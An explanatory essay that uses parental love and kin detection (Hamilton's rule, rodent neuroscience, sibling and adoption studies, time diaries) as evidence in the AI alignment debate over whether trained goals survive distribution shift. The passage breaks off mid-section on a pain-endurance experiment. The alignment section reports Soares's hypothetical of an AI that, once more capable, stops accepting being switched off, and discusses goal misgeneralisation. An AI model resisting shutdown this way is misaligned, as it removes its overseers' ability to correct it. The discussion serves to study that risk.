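# Parental love and kin attachment as evidence about whether trained motivations survive in new environments

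## What is the argument from evolution, and why does parental love count against it?

The argument from evolution uses human evolution as evidence that advanced artificial intelligence could be dangerous. Natural selection shaped humans by one criterion, how well their genes spread, yet hardly anyone today lives to spread their genes, and many people use contraception. Some AI researchers infer that a system trained towards one goal may end up pursuing another, and that the difference will become apparent only once the system is capable enough to remake its surroundings. The natural reply is that people also love their children. They did so when all humans were foragers and still do in very different surroundings, so at least one evolved motivation appears to have survived the change. The strength of this reply depends partly on what selection favoured, which is not quite the same as having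 children.

### Fitness and Hamilton's rule

In evolutionary biology, an organism's fitness is its expected number of offspring. By this measure alone, when helping others leaves the helper with fewer offspring, natural selection would seem to favor organisms that accept help and give none. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton explained much of why such helping evolves anyway. Relatives share genes through common ancestors, so a gene that makes its bearer help a sister can spread through the sister's children, who are more likely than strangers to carry copies of it.

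Hamilton's rule gives the condition. As Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, states it, selection makes a trait more common if and only if

*rb* − *c* > 0

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the one who receives the help (both in offspring), and *r* is their relatedness. In the simplest version, relatedness is the probability that the two carry copies of the same ancestral gene at a given place in the genome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the usual values: ½ for full siblings, ½ for parent and child, ¼ for grandparent and grandchild, ⅛ for full cousins.

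Suppose a woman forgoes one child of her own to help her full brother raise his. Then *c* is 1 and *r* is 0.5, so the rule requires 0.5 × *b* > 1, which means her brother must have more than two extra children as a result. If he has exactly two extra, selection neither favors nor disfavors the gene for helping. A cousin would need to have more than eight extra children.

Biologists have checked the rule in the wild. Some long-tailed tits, a species of small songbird, help other pairs rear their broods. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* reports that helping lowers a bird's chance of surviving to breed, a loss of 0.0287 "genetic equivalents". A helper also raises each nestling's chance of joining the breeding population by about 0.062. Multiplying that by a brood of 8.9, by the 53 per cent of nestlings that are male (the study counts male recruits), and by an average relatedness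 of only 0.16 gives a genetic benefit of about 0.047, which outweighs the loss from the helper's own lower survival.

*Inclusive genetic fitness* measures how well an individual's genes spread, counting its own offspring and its effect on relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. Birch explains that Hamilton avoided double counting by first subtracting whatever part of an individual's reproduction was due to other people's help or harm, then adding the individual's own effects on others. If a woman feeds her full sister's son through a famine that would otherwise have killed him, she gets credit for half an offspring, and his mother gets none for his survival.

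Relatedness, benefit and cost in this accounting are statistics of a population, and they don't specify what an animal that helps wants or thinks. The tits don't calculate them, and neither did any human ancestor.

### Why selection left people with proxies

Selection can favour fitness without making creatures try to be fit. The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, argued that assuming otherwise confuses the process that shapes organisms with the psychological machinery that results. Past selection built the machinery, but whether the machinery still promotes fitness depends on whether present conditions resemble the old ones in the particular respects on which it relies. A motivation may therefore fail after a small change that removes the one thing it depended on, or survive an enormous change that leaves that thing alone.

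Tooby and Cosmides later described organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took up the phrase in his essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, with taste as the example. In the *ancestral environment*, meaning the conditions in which a human trait was selected, sugar and fat were scarce, and a liking for them led people to the food they most needed. Now that ice cream is cheap, the effect of this liking on health, and perhaps on reproduction, has reversed, but the liking does not adjust in response.

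A liking of this kind is a *proxy*, something a creature wants for its own sake that used to go along with fitness. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky explains why selection produced proxies rather than creatures that simply wanted to spread their genes and worked out for themselves when to eat and when to stop. Brains that learn from reward evolved millions of years before brains that reason about distant consequences. No early animal could work out that eating fruit in autumn would put on fat that would help it survive the winter and breed in spring, but a brain for which fruit tasted good could evolve. When human ancestors began to reason about the future, they reasoned about how to get the things that already felt rewarding. Replacing all those rewards with one explicit goal would have meant rebuilding the brain's motivational system, and selection works by small changes to what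 is already there. In any case, nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, so human ancestors could not have thought of it as a goal.

No one has tested this reconstruction as a whole, but it explains the variety of things people want better than a hidden urge to spread genes would. Grandmothers love their grandchildren and also want to go on living. In Yudkowsky's example, a grandmother who cared only about fitness would look after her grandchildren until she became a net drain on the family's resources, and would then kill herself.

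The same essay's list of proxies includes love of one's children, alongside the taste for sugar and fat. Fitness explains why this love exists, but parents really do love their children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Elliott Sober's argument that if taking good care of children raises fitness, parents who really care about their children's welfare will out-reproduce parents who only act as if they do.

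### From human evolution to AI

Developers train a modern AI system with gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts the system's internal numbers a little at a time so that its outputs score better on some measure. They hope the result is *aligned*, meaning that it pursues what they intended. Two texts from 2022 argue that the example of human evolution should worry them: *AGI Ruin*, by Yudkowsky of MIRI, and *A central AI alignment problem*, by his colleague Nate Soares. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can learn and act across as many domains as a person can.) Their combined argument is as follows.

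1. Natural selection optimised human ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, a simple and exact criterion, and for nothing else.
2. The minds that resulted did not have this criterion as their goal. They had proxies, which in the ancestral environment led to much the same behaviour.
3. Human intelligence then proved to work far outside the conditions that had shaped it. People landed on the Moon, and it did not take generations of selection among rocket engineers to get them there.
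4. The same intelligence gave people options that their ancestors had lacked, and their behaviour came apart from fitness. They invented contraception, and went on using it after they had learned what sex evolved for.
5. AI training also optimises a mind from the outside, against a score, and nobody has a general method for making the score, or the intention behind it, into the goal the mind pursues.
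6. Developers cannot train on the truly dangerous situations, because a misaligned system that failed in one would do the damage for real. Whatever alignment they produce in safe conditions has to hold in very different ones.
7. So an AI's abilities will carry over to the new conditions, and its alignment will not.

Soares calls the moment described in the last step the *sharp left turn*. *Distribution shift* is the general name for a change from the situations in which a system was shaped to those in which it now acts. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system stays competent through such a shift but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Soares illustrates the sharp left turn with an imaginary company that trains an AI in video games to let certain characters switch it off. The training works, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the system's abilities increase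 sharply, its reasoning now shows that being switched off would block its goals, and it stops accepting being switched off.

Contraception is the main human example because it is so clear. For nearly all of the human past, wanting sex was enough to produce children, so people did not need a separate desire to copy their genes. Contraception lets people have sex without producing children, and they use it deliberately. Soares points out that people who understand inclusive fitness do not ask to have their enjoyment of food and sex replaced by calculation.

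MIRI's list adds a claim about timing. Yudkowsky writes that human behaviour diverged from fitness late, rather than with the start of farming, in a burst of technology that was very fast by the standards of natural selection. Several things that had kept behaviour in line with fitness failed together. An AI that looked well aligned through most of its development could also diverge late and quickly. Jacob Cannell, a critic of the argument, notes in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old and that many pre-modern peoples knew of herbal contraceptives. The sudden change was that contraception became cheap, reliable and available to most people. This still supports Yudkowsky's argument, though it makes the change look more like one of degree.

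However, the desire for sex did not weaken or change its object when contraception appeared. It still produces the same behaviour, but that behaviour need not lead to reproduction. Whether the motivation failed to generalise or generalised well to a changed world depends on whether we judge it by reproduction or by the behaviour it produces.

### Why abilities should travel further than goals

An analogy with one species would be weak support for so broad a conclusion, so both writers give a reason to expect the pattern in general, which is that experience corrects false beliefs but not goals. When a belief is false, Yudkowsky says, "reality hits back". Predictions fail, plans go wrong, and a mind that learns will correct itself. There is roughly one right answer to what the world is like, and every kind of experience pushes beliefs towards it. A forager who is wrong about where the water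 is goes thirsty, but if she wants her child to live and has no wish about her genes, no observation will show her to be wrong, because wanting this isn't a factual error.

Soares makes the same point by comparing good reasoning to a well that many different kinds of training will tip a system into, since accurate reasoning is useful for almost any purpose. He argues that this reasoning doesn't determine the system's goals, and that no comparable slope leads towards the goal its makers had in mind. He adds that better reasoning may weaken restraints that training put in place, as with the off switch.

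Natural selection and AI training do correct some goals. People whose desires lead them to have no children leave no descendants, and an AI system that pursues the wrong goal scores badly in training wherever the difference shows. Yudkowsky's claim is about cases where the difference doesn't show in time. Training can penalize a bad goal only in the situations it includes, and natural selection is far too slow to keep pace with the contraceptive pill. The review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) adds that humans caused most of their distribution shift themselves. Each discovery opened up new choices, some of which led to further discoveries, and there is no reason to think the process has finished.

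The same review sets out an opposing view, that goals generalize further than abilities. Knowing what one wants is usually easier than knowing how to get it. A person with no idea how to engineer a plague, for example, can firmly oppose anyone doing so. If training can give an AI preferences of that sort at all, they may cover situations well beyond its skill. The disagreement is then about how firmly those preferences would hold as the AI's understanding changes, which arguments about feedback do not settle. Evidence from actual motivations that have been through a shift of this size would help, and the only ones we have are human.

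### The counterpoint

If the human case is the only case, it matters which human motivations one looks at. Yudkowsky's list of proxies includes both the desire for sex and love of one's children. The counterpoint is that natural selection, with no foresight or understanding, produced creatures who care intensely about particular weak and dependent others. Those creatures then acquired writing, cities, medicine, contraception and the theory of evolution, and they still feed their children, sit up with them when they are ill and grieve for them if they die, even when they know how that love evolved. On this view, motivations do not always break down when abilities increase rapidly, and AI developers, who can foresee problems and test for them, ought to be able to do at least as well as natural selection did. Soares grants that people who foresee the difficulties have a better chance than natural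 selection had, though he does not think current proposals come close to using that advantage.

Parental love is a forceful example because of the relation between the two parties. A parent of a small child has nearly all the power and willingly uses much of it for the child's good, which is roughly what people would hope for from an AI far more capable than they are. The example of contraception concerns a different relation, in which creatures escape the control of the process that made them.

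One question is whether the motivation *transferred*, meaning that it kept producing the behaviour it was selected for after the distribution shift. The answer depends partly on how parents and relatives behave in conditions their ancestors never met, and partly on what we take the selected behaviour to be. If it is looking after the children one has, the record looks good at first sight. If it is leaving many descendants, it matters that people who love children often have few of them. Cannell goes further than most and calls human evolution an alignment success because there are now so many humans.

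The other question is whether that much transfer would be enough in an AI. Parents do not love all children as they love their own, and an AI might come to care just as steadily about something that only resembled human welfare during training. A person can therefore accept the whole counterpoint about parents and still expect things to go badly. The answer also depends on how good an outcome one requires. Yudkowsky sets a very low bar in MIRI's list. He says he would accept a powerful AI that did its job with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and that if anyone at all survives, the problem has been solved. Even weak or uneven care could be enough to meet that standard, provided that it was care for people and that it lasted.

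## How do parents and relatives come to care?

A mother's care for her child begins to form before birth. Hormones alter her brain during pregnancy and birth, and the baby's cries, smell and touch act on that altered brain. Over months of contact, a general readiness to look after babies becomes attachment to one child. Fathers, adoptive parents and siblings don't go through pregnancy, so their attachment has to start from other cues, many of which concern who lives with whom. Nearly all the detail about brain circuits comes from rats and mice, because researchers can destroy or stimulate particular cells in a rodent and watch how it then treats a pup. The human evidence is mostly brain scans, hormone measurements and questionnaires, which show correlation better than causation.

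### How pregnancy prepares the brain

Virgin female mice often look after a strange pup, while virgin males typically attack it. Pregnancy makes females' care far more reliable. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) reports that by the last days of pregnancy, a female mouse treats pups just as a mother does. Two ovarian hormones, progesterone and oestradiol, drive this change, and both their order and their amounts matter. In rats without ovaries, oestradiol makes them start carrying pups to the nest sooner, and a smaller dose is enough after four to ten days of progesterone.

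Both hormones act on the medial preoptic area, a part of the hypothalamus near the base of the brain. Female rats with damage there stop retrieving pups, grooming them and building nests, although they have no major trouble moving or perceiving. Researchers have repeated the finding in mice, sheep and marmosets. Marmosets are primates, which makes it more likely that the region has a similar function in people.

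Within this area, cells that produce a signalling molecule called galanin are especially important. The review *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice* reports that destroying these cells severely impairs parenting in both sexes, and that stimulating them in virgin males suppresses the killing of pups. During pregnancy, the hormone oestradiol makes the cells less active at rest but easier to excite, and progesterone adds connections from other cells. As a result, fewer galanin cells are active at any time, but they respond more strongly and selectively to pups. When researchers deleted the receptor for either hormone from these cells alone, pregnancy no longer increased care.

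A neighbouring region, the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, contains cells that promote attacks on pups. These cells and the cells in the preoptic area that promote care inhibit each other, and an animal's reproductive state shifts the balance between them. A male that kills pups therefore already has the circuits for looking after them.

During birth, the stretching of the uterine wall as the baby descends also prompts the mother's pituitary gland to release oxytocin and prolactin. McCullough and Pedersen (2013), in *The Evolution of Generosity*, describe these hormones as both advancing labour and activating the brain's parenting circuits. Oxytocin seems to matter most at the beginning. In rats and sheep, delivering it to the brain encourages maternal behaviour, and blocking it delays the onset. Mice that lack oxytocin or its receptor are slow to start caring for pups, but Jamieson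 and Kohl note that their deficits are surprisingly subtle once they have started. Prolactin has a more lasting role. Mice without its receptor in the preoptic area still produce milk but do not care for their young.

The same hormones rise and fall in pregnant women. How they change in late pregnancy predicts how sensitively a woman later responds to her baby, and changes in her grey matter volume correlate with the quality of her attachment. These results fit the rodent findings but don't establish that the same causes operate in women.

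### How a baby becomes rewarding

A mother gives up energy, time and sleep to care for her baby. McCullough and Pedersen cite a figure of about 670 extra kilocalories a day for a woman who feeds her baby only breast milk. Something has to make her value the baby more than food or rest. Researchers can measure this motivation directly in rats. Mothers will press a lever to get access to pups, and in one experimental set-up they pressed more for pups than for cocaine.

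Dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal reward, is central to this effect. *Neurobiology of Maternal Behavior in Nonhuman Mammals* reports that damage to the nucleus accumbens, where many dopamine-releasing cells send their signals, reduces both pup retrieval and bar-pressing for pups. Dopamine also seems to be involved in learning to care for pups. In virgin female mice learning to do this, dopamine cells are most active at the moment of contact with a pup, and their activity declines as the mouse gets better at retrieving. When experimenters briefly silenced these cells during contact, the mice retrieved less well afterwards. Brain scans of human mothers show activity in the corresponding reward regions when the mothers see or hear a baby, often more for their own baby than for an unfamiliar one.

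Parents detect these cues through several senses. A mouse finds a distant pup by its ultrasonic calls and smell, and up close relies on touch and on chemicals it detects by contact. Human mothers recognise their babies by sight, sound and smell almost from birth, and a baby's cry can make a breastfeeding mother's milk flow. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed in 1943 that a baby's facial proportions, such as a large head, high forehead and big eyes, also prompt adults to care. Puppies and cartoon animals have these proportions too, so the cue is only loosely specific to human babies.

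Some infant cues are unpleasant at first. Virgin female mice find a pup's distress call aversive, but repeated contact with pups weakens the pathway that carries the aversion. Some brain responses are also hard to trigger with imitations. One set of connections from the galanin cells responds to live pups and their odour, but not to recorded calls or pup-like objects.

### Care without pregnancy

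Males help to raise young in only 3 to 5 per cent of mammal species, including humans. Skin-to-skin contact with a newborn releases oxytocin in human fathers as it does in mothers, according to *Interactions of Oxytocin and Dopamine*, so fathers have at least one way to become attached that doesn't require pregnancy.

Contact with pups can be enough to make rodents care for them. If researchers repeatedly place pups with a virgin female that at first avoids them, she will usually begin to retrieve and lick them and to crouch over them as if nursing. Biologists call this sensitisation. It also occurs in males and in females without ovaries or a pituitary gland, so it does not depend on the hormones of pregnancy. It appears to use the same preoptic and reward circuits as in mothers, and the change can last for weeks or months. Virgin mice that live with a mother and her litter learn faster,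 partly by watching her and partly because she herds them towards the pups.

Sensitisation is the closest animal counterpart to adoption. An adoptive parent also starts with an unrelated infant and no hormonal preparation, and then has a great deal of contact with the child. Human attachment can plausibly grow in a similar way, though a rat's readiness to lick a pup is very different from a parent's love for an adopted daughter.

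Experience also makes care harder to disrupt. Hunger can lead virgin female mice to neglect or attack pups, because the cells that drive feeding inhibit the preoptic area. But Jamieson and Kohl report that hunger does not provoke attacks by females that have already had repeated contact with pups. A stress hormone that can provoke infanticide in inexperienced rats does not do so in experienced ones. Severe stress can still cause rodent mothers to neglect their young and, in extreme cases, to attack them, so attachment strengthens care relative to other drives, but those drives still compete with it.

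### How people recognise their siblings

Evolved care helps spread the genes behind it only if it goes to relatives. People can't see relatedness directly, so their minds use cues to determine whom to treat as a relative, which is called *kin detection*. A mother has an almost perfect cue because she gave birth to the child. Siblings need a cue of their own, and a father has to infer more than a mother does. McCullough and Pedersen suggest that men could rule out the children of women they never slept with, then notice which infants a recent partner is nursing.

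Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, predicted two cues that children use to recognize siblings. If a child in the ancestral environment saw her mother nursing a newborn, the baby was very probably her brother or sister. Younger siblings cannot use this cue for older ones, because they were not yet alive to see it, but they could use years of living together, since parents kept their children close until the children were nearly adult.

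The study compared the childhoods of more than 600 people, mostly students, with their present feelings. In the part on altruism, 154 people aged 16 to 21 answered questions about 287 sibling relationships. They reported how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and rated from 0 to 6 how willing they would be to donate a kidney to that sibling. Other groups rated how disgusting they would find sex with a sibling, or ranked incest between a brother and sister among 19 moral offences.

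When people had not seen their mother caring for the sibling as a newborn, years of living together predicted all these measures, with more years predicting more help and a stronger aversion to incest. When they had seen this care, their altruism and aversion were high regardless of how long they had lived together. The correlations with altruism for older siblings, who could have had both cues, were:

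| Cue | Correlation with altruism | After controlling for the other cue |
|---|---|---|
| Saw mother caring for the newborn | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Years of living together | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Lieberman and colleagues infer that the mind combines the cues into one estimate of relatedness for each familiar person, and that both the motive to help and the aversion to incest depend on this estimate, which they call a kinship index. If each cue added warmth independently, years spent together should still have had a separate effect. They also argue that evolution must have specified the main cues in advance. A child could not learn which cues indicate relatedness, because she would already have to know who her relatives were to check them.

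Years of living together predicted altruism and sexual aversion even toward siblings whom people knew to be adopted or step-siblings, so conscious beliefs about kinship made less difference than one might expect. Shared years are also unlikely to be merely a sign of a stable or traditional home, because moral opposition to incest increased with years spent living with a sibling of the opposite sex but not of the same sex.

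The effects are modest, though. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in altruism, and 84 per cent of older siblings had seen their mother with the newborn, so the comparison depends on the small minority who had not. To be scored as having the cue, people had to have lived with the sibling from its birth and be certain that they shared a biological mother, so the measure mixes a childhood observation with adult knowledge. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for beliefs about kinship, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. People who say they would donate a kidney also may not do it.

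Later work supports the pattern. Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016), in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, report six studies from California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina. The first Californian sample matches the 2007 altruism sample in university, mean age and questions, so the two may overlap, but the other samples are new. The most informative study took place in a village of about 600 people in Dominica, where kin live in clusters of households and most people grow some of their own food. Villagers said how willing they would be to give a sibling half their payment for the interview, nurse the sibling through an illness, or serve some of the sibling's jail sentence. The number of years they had lived with the sibling again mattered less for those who had seen their mother with the sibling as a newborn.

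Seeing one's *father* with the newborn had no effect in these studies. It could in principle help people tell full siblings from half-siblings, but it is a less reliable cue because men sometimes unknowingly raise other men's children. Sznycer and colleagues cite estimates that 2 to 9 per cent of men in foraging populations do so.

### When unrelated children grow up together

If living together makes people feel like kin, unrelated children who share a home should come to feel like siblings. Two unusual customs made it possible to test this, and the main evidence from both is about sexual interest.

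In parts of China and Taiwan until the mid-twentieth century, a family could adopt a small girl and raise her to marry its son. Some mothers nursed their future daughters-in-law. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf called these marriages "minor" and compared them with "major" marriages, in which the couple usually first met on their wedding day. In *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem*, Wolf draws on household registers that Taiwan's Japanese colonial government began in 1905. Women whose husbands' families had adopted them early had 40 per cent fewer children than women in major marriages and were three times as likely to divorce.

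The effect also varied with the girl's age when she arrived. Wives who joined the household in their first year of life had about 185 births per thousand years of marriage. The figure was 210 for those who arrived at two, 238 at four and 265 at ten.

Other explanations are possible. Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, point out that adoption may have traumatised the girls, or their new families may have treated them worse than the son, making them resent him. Minor marriages also brought less status and ceremony. And low fertility is only indirect evidence of low desire, and weaker evidence of aversion, since most of these couples had children.

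One of Wolf's comparisons makes the adoption explanation less likely. Some families adopted a girl before their son was born, so he was the infant when the couple met. These marriages produced almost as few births as those in which the girl had been the infant (193 births per thousand years against 180), and the girl's age at adoption made no clear difference. If the damage came from losing her first family, her age should have mattered here as well. The samples are small, but early contact itself seems to have had some effect.

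The evidence from Israel is weaker than its fame suggests. Until the early 1980s, most kibbutzim (collective farming communities) raised children of similar age together in a communal house, where they ate, bathed and slept. In the 1970s the anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages from 211 kibbutzim and found only 14 between members of the same peer group. But *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* (Shor, 2015) notes that a later reanalysis found this was close to the number expected by chance, given how many other partners were available.

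Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 people who grew up in this system. More than half recalled moderate or strong attraction to at least one peer, and almost none recalled aversion. Many had not acted on the attraction because an affair could have damaged a close group. Critics replied that people may exaggerate past feelings in a face-to-face interview, and the study did not compare attraction to peers with attraction to anyone else. Lieberman and Thalma Lobel surveyed 49 people from kibbutzim and found that men reported less attraction to women they had lived with longer as children. The relationship was reversed among women. These studies suggest that growing up together can reduce sexual interest but does not reliably produce disgust.

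Researchers also disagree about whether living together is a stronger cue at some ages than at others. Lieberman and colleagues found that total years together predicted feelings better than the age at which living together began. Wolf found that the first three years of life were especially important. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, also reports evidence for a sensitive period, at least among men who had not seen their mother caring for the sister as a newborn.

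Altruism bears more directly than sexual interest on whether care carries over to new conditions. The evidence on altruism is thinner but points the same way. Sznycer and colleagues note that the survey of 49 people also found more altruism between peers who grew up together. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* found that, in families that combine children from earlier relationships, living together influenced sibling relations more than genetic relatedness did. This evidence suggests that the cues can create brotherly feeling between people who share no recent ancestor, even when they know they are unrelated.

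### Cuckoos and simple rules

Birds make the same kind of error, with much worse consequences. Many birds treat any chick in their nest as their own. This usually works because the eggs in a bird's nest are usually its own, but a cuckoo can lay an egg there and leave the owners to raise the chick. A small warbler will keep feeding a cuckoo chick even after it has grown far larger than the warbler.

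Humans, like birds, use crude rules to identify kin. "The baby my mother is nursing is my sibling" is hardly more sophisticated than "any young in my nest are mine". If a hospital sent a couple home with the wrong baby, they would probably come to love it just as they would have loved their own. Some animals use more than one cue. Belding's ground squirrels are less aggressive towards animals they grew up with, related or not, but females are also less aggressive towards sisters they have never met than towards unrelated strangers, apparently because they can smell the relationship.

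The cuckoo also differs from the kibbutz because selection favours cuckoos that exploit whatever cue the host uses, so hosts face deception that becomes harder to detect over time. Nobody designed the kibbutz to exploit human kin detection. A cue may therefore remain reliable through accidental changes and still fail against something that benefits from exploiting it.

### Do many cues produce a concept of "my child"?

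Cues can explain whom a person comes to love, but a parent's love is not simply a response to them. A mother still cares about her son when he is forty, has lost his baby face and lives abroad. Some writers on AI alignment have proposed that this is because a child gives its mother many separate rewards, through its smell, its weight in her arms, its smile and later its telling her that it is happy. The simplest thing connecting these rewards is the child's wellbeing, so a mind that learns from them comes to value that wellbeing and no longer depends on any one cue. On this account, a creature with only one cue would learn to value the cue itself.

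The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes how such learning could work in his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He divides the brain into a learning system, which includes the cortex and starts life with almost no knowledge, and a steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits are largely specified by genes. Genes cannot attach a reward directly to the concept "my child", because each brain forms that concept for itself, in cells that are not determined in advance. But genes can specify rough detectors for things like a cry or the touch of skin. When a detector responds, the steering system produces a reward or a feeling, and the learning system learns to predict it from whatever else was happening at the time. Eventually the thought of the child is enough to produce the feeling.

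Much of the rodent evidence fits this account. The preoptic area is part of the hypothalamus, dopamine released on contact improves later care, and experience strongly shapes how a mouse's auditory cortex responds to pup calls. But the two systems are less sharply divided than the account might suggest. Jamieson and Kohl emphasise that hormones and experience remodel the hypothalamic circuits too. Byrnes also considers how human social instincts work in detail to be an unsolved problem.

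The most direct test of whether care depends on one cue or several is an old experiment on rats. Depriving mothers of one sense had little effect on their response to pups, but depriving them of two or more strongly impaired it, as we would expect if several cues can substitute for one another. In humans, blind parents do not seem to love their children any less, though this is a common impression and has not been measured.

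Other findings are less favourable to the hypothesis. In mice, disrupting smell alone impairs maternal behaviour, especially retrieval. In virgin male mice, removing the organ that detects certain chemical signals abolishes attacks on pups and reveals caring behaviour, so a single sensory channel can determine whether a male attacks pups or cares for them. A ewe's bond with her own lamb depends heavily on smell. If drugs temporarily silence an odour-processing part of her amygdala in the first hours after birth, she later has trouble recognising her lamb's smell. A strong and selective attachment can evidently form without many interchangeable cues. In the human sibling studies, the stronger cue replaced the weaker one, whereas under the hypothesis the two should reinforce each other.

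Redundancy would not show that a mother has formed a concept of her child's welfare. A rat that can find pups by smell when it cannot hear them may just have two ways of triggering the same behaviour. Oxytocin matters less once care is under way, and experience helps protect care against hunger and stress. These are better signs that something learned has taken over from the original triggers, but the animal may have learned only a habit or a particular smell.

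Human parents plainly do have the concept. They vaccinate a child who screams at the needle, which makes little sense if they want only smiles and quiet, and they save for an education that will take the child away from home. It is less clear whether they have the concept because the rewards were many and varied, since language, foresight and cultural knowledge of what children need could also explain it. The rat experiment removed senses from mothers that were already nursing, so it tested how care continues, not how it forms. A better test would limit the cues available to some animals while attachment was forming, then change the surroundings and check whether those animals looked after their young less well than animals that had learned from many cues.

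## Does care for children and kin hold up in conditions evolution never met?

People in rich countries raise children in conditions no forager experienced. Many parents work for wages away from home, schools take the children for much of the day, formula can replace breast milk, and television and phones can fill free evenings. If parental care depended on forager life as a whole, it should have weakened by now. The relevant evidence concerns how people treat existing children and living relatives, because how many children people choose to have is a separate matter.

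### Parents' time with their children

The longest record comes from time diaries, in which people write down everything they do in a day. In *Educational Gradients in Parents' Child-Care Time Across Countries, 1965–2012*, Dotti Sani and Treas (2016) pooled diaries from 122,271 parents in eleven Western countries who lived with at least one child under 13. Child care included feeding, washing, putting to bed, nursing through illness, reading, playing, supervising and helping with homework. They estimated how long an average parent spent on it, adjusting for factors such as the parent's age and job and the number of children.

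| Minutes of child care a day | 1965 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers, all | 54 | 104 |
| Mothers with higher education | about 50 | 123 |
| Mothers without it | about 50 | 94 |
| Fathers, all | 16 | 59 |
| Fathers with higher education | 18 | 74 |
| Fathers without it | 15 | 50 |

These figures are points on a fitted trend, and few countries contributed diaries from near its start or end. Only the United States, France and Yugoslavia supplied any from the mid-1960s, and only the United States supplied any after 2008. Contrary to the trend, French mothers spent less time on child care over the decades. In France, Norway and Slovenia, the time that fathers with less schooling spent on child care hardly changed.

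The time American parents spend on child care has stayed high since. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average hours per day parents spent caring for and helping household children*, mothers with a child under six spent 2.53 hours a day on child care as their main activity in 2025, and fathers 1.66 hours. Axios' *College-educated fathers are stepping it up at home* (2026) describes a working paper by Ariel Binder of the American Institute for Boys and Men. Binder found that between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024, partnered, college-educated fathers of young children cut their paid work by six hours a week and added more than four hours of child care and housework.

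The rise in parents' child-care time is surprising on economic grounds, because more mothers took paid jobs over the same decades and fathers' working hours did not fall. Educated parents give up the most pay for each hour at home and can best afford a babysitter, yet their child-care time grew the most. Parents have more other ways to spend their time than they did in 1965, but by this measure those have not displaced child care.

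Human genes did not change appreciably between 1965 and 2012, so something else must have tripled fathers' child-care time, and the table should not be read as a measure of parental love. In *How American Dads Became the Parents Their Fathers Never Were*, Thompson and Sunderji consider possible explanations for the United States. Women's employment can't fully explain the increase, because mothers' child-care time rose too, and because fathers' time rose fastest in the 1990s and early 2000s, after households with a single male earner had declined most steeply. Fathers do say that few things make them happier than being with their children. But the economists Garey and Valerie Ramey blame competition for places at good colleges, which they say pushed educated parents to spend more time coaching and driving their children. Another economist, Erik Hurst, objects that most of the widening gap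 in child-care time between more and less educated parents comes from parents of children under five, who are many years from applying to college.

A father who spent sixteen minutes a day on child care in 1965 may have loved his children as much as his grandson loves his. The people around him thought a good father brought home a wage. How much time parents spend on care depends both on their love and on what their society expects of a loving parent, and the time diaries can't separate the two.

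Comparison with foragers gives no sign that modern fathers do less child care. In *Why fatherhood matters more than ever before*, the psychologist Darby Saxbe compares American fathers of infants with Aka fathers in the Congo basin, whom some have called the best fathers in the world. The Americans report about 125 minutes a day of child care as their main activity and another 394 minutes of watching the child while doing something else. The anthropologist Barry Hewlett recorded 57 and 96 minutes, respectively, for the Aka. Saxbe warns that the comparison is rough because Hewlett observed the Aka fathers, while the Americans filled in their own diaries.

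Other relatives do seem to provide less care than they once did. Among the Agta, foragers in the Philippines, mothers provided only about a quarter of child care and fathers about 7 per cent. Siblings, grandparents, other kin and neighbours provided the rest. A modern child may therefore get more care from her parents than an Agta child does, and less from everyone else. Part of the parents' extra effort would then make up for helpers who now live elsewhere.

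### Adopted children

Adoption removes the genetic link between parent and child but leaves nearly everything else about parenthood in place. Hamilton, Cheng and Powell (2007), in *Adoptive Parents, Adaptive Parents*, used a large American survey that followed children from kindergarten into first grade. They compared how much money, time and attention parents invested in their children in families with two adoptive parents and in other types of family. Before any adjustments, adoptive parents invested more than parents in every other type of family, including those with two biological parents. Some of this advantage came from adoptive parents' higher incomes and better education. When the researchers adjusted for those differences, adoptive parents and pairs of biological parents invested about equally.

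Families differ in many ways that a survey does not record, so it is better to compare children in the same home. Gibson (2009) studied American parents who had at least one adopted and one genetic child, and predicted from kin selection (the spread of genes through help to relatives) that they would favour the genetic child. Instead, the parents gave more to the adopted children, particularly towards their education. The adopted children also had more problems, including arrests and treatment for addiction or mental illness, and Gibson explains the result as parents responding to greater need.

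If that explanation is right, it matters more than the averages do. Adoptive parents who give extra help to a child in difficulty are responding to how the child is doing. Unlike a warbler that mistakes a cuckoo chick for its own, they know the child carries none of their family's genes.

Adoptive parents are an unusual group, however. They wanted a child badly enough to apply for one, often after years of trying, and an agency then inspected their home and finances. Their record shows that people can care for an unrelated child as strongly as for a biological one, but not that a randomly chosen adult would.

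### What people endure for a relative

Most research on kindness to relatives has relied on what people say they would do. In *Kinship and altruism*, Madsen, Tunney and colleagues (2007) wanted to measure a sacrifice people actually made, so they used pain. Volunteers held a sitting position against a wall without a chair, with their thighs and calves at right angles. The position is bearable at first, but the pain increases sharply after about 100 seconds.

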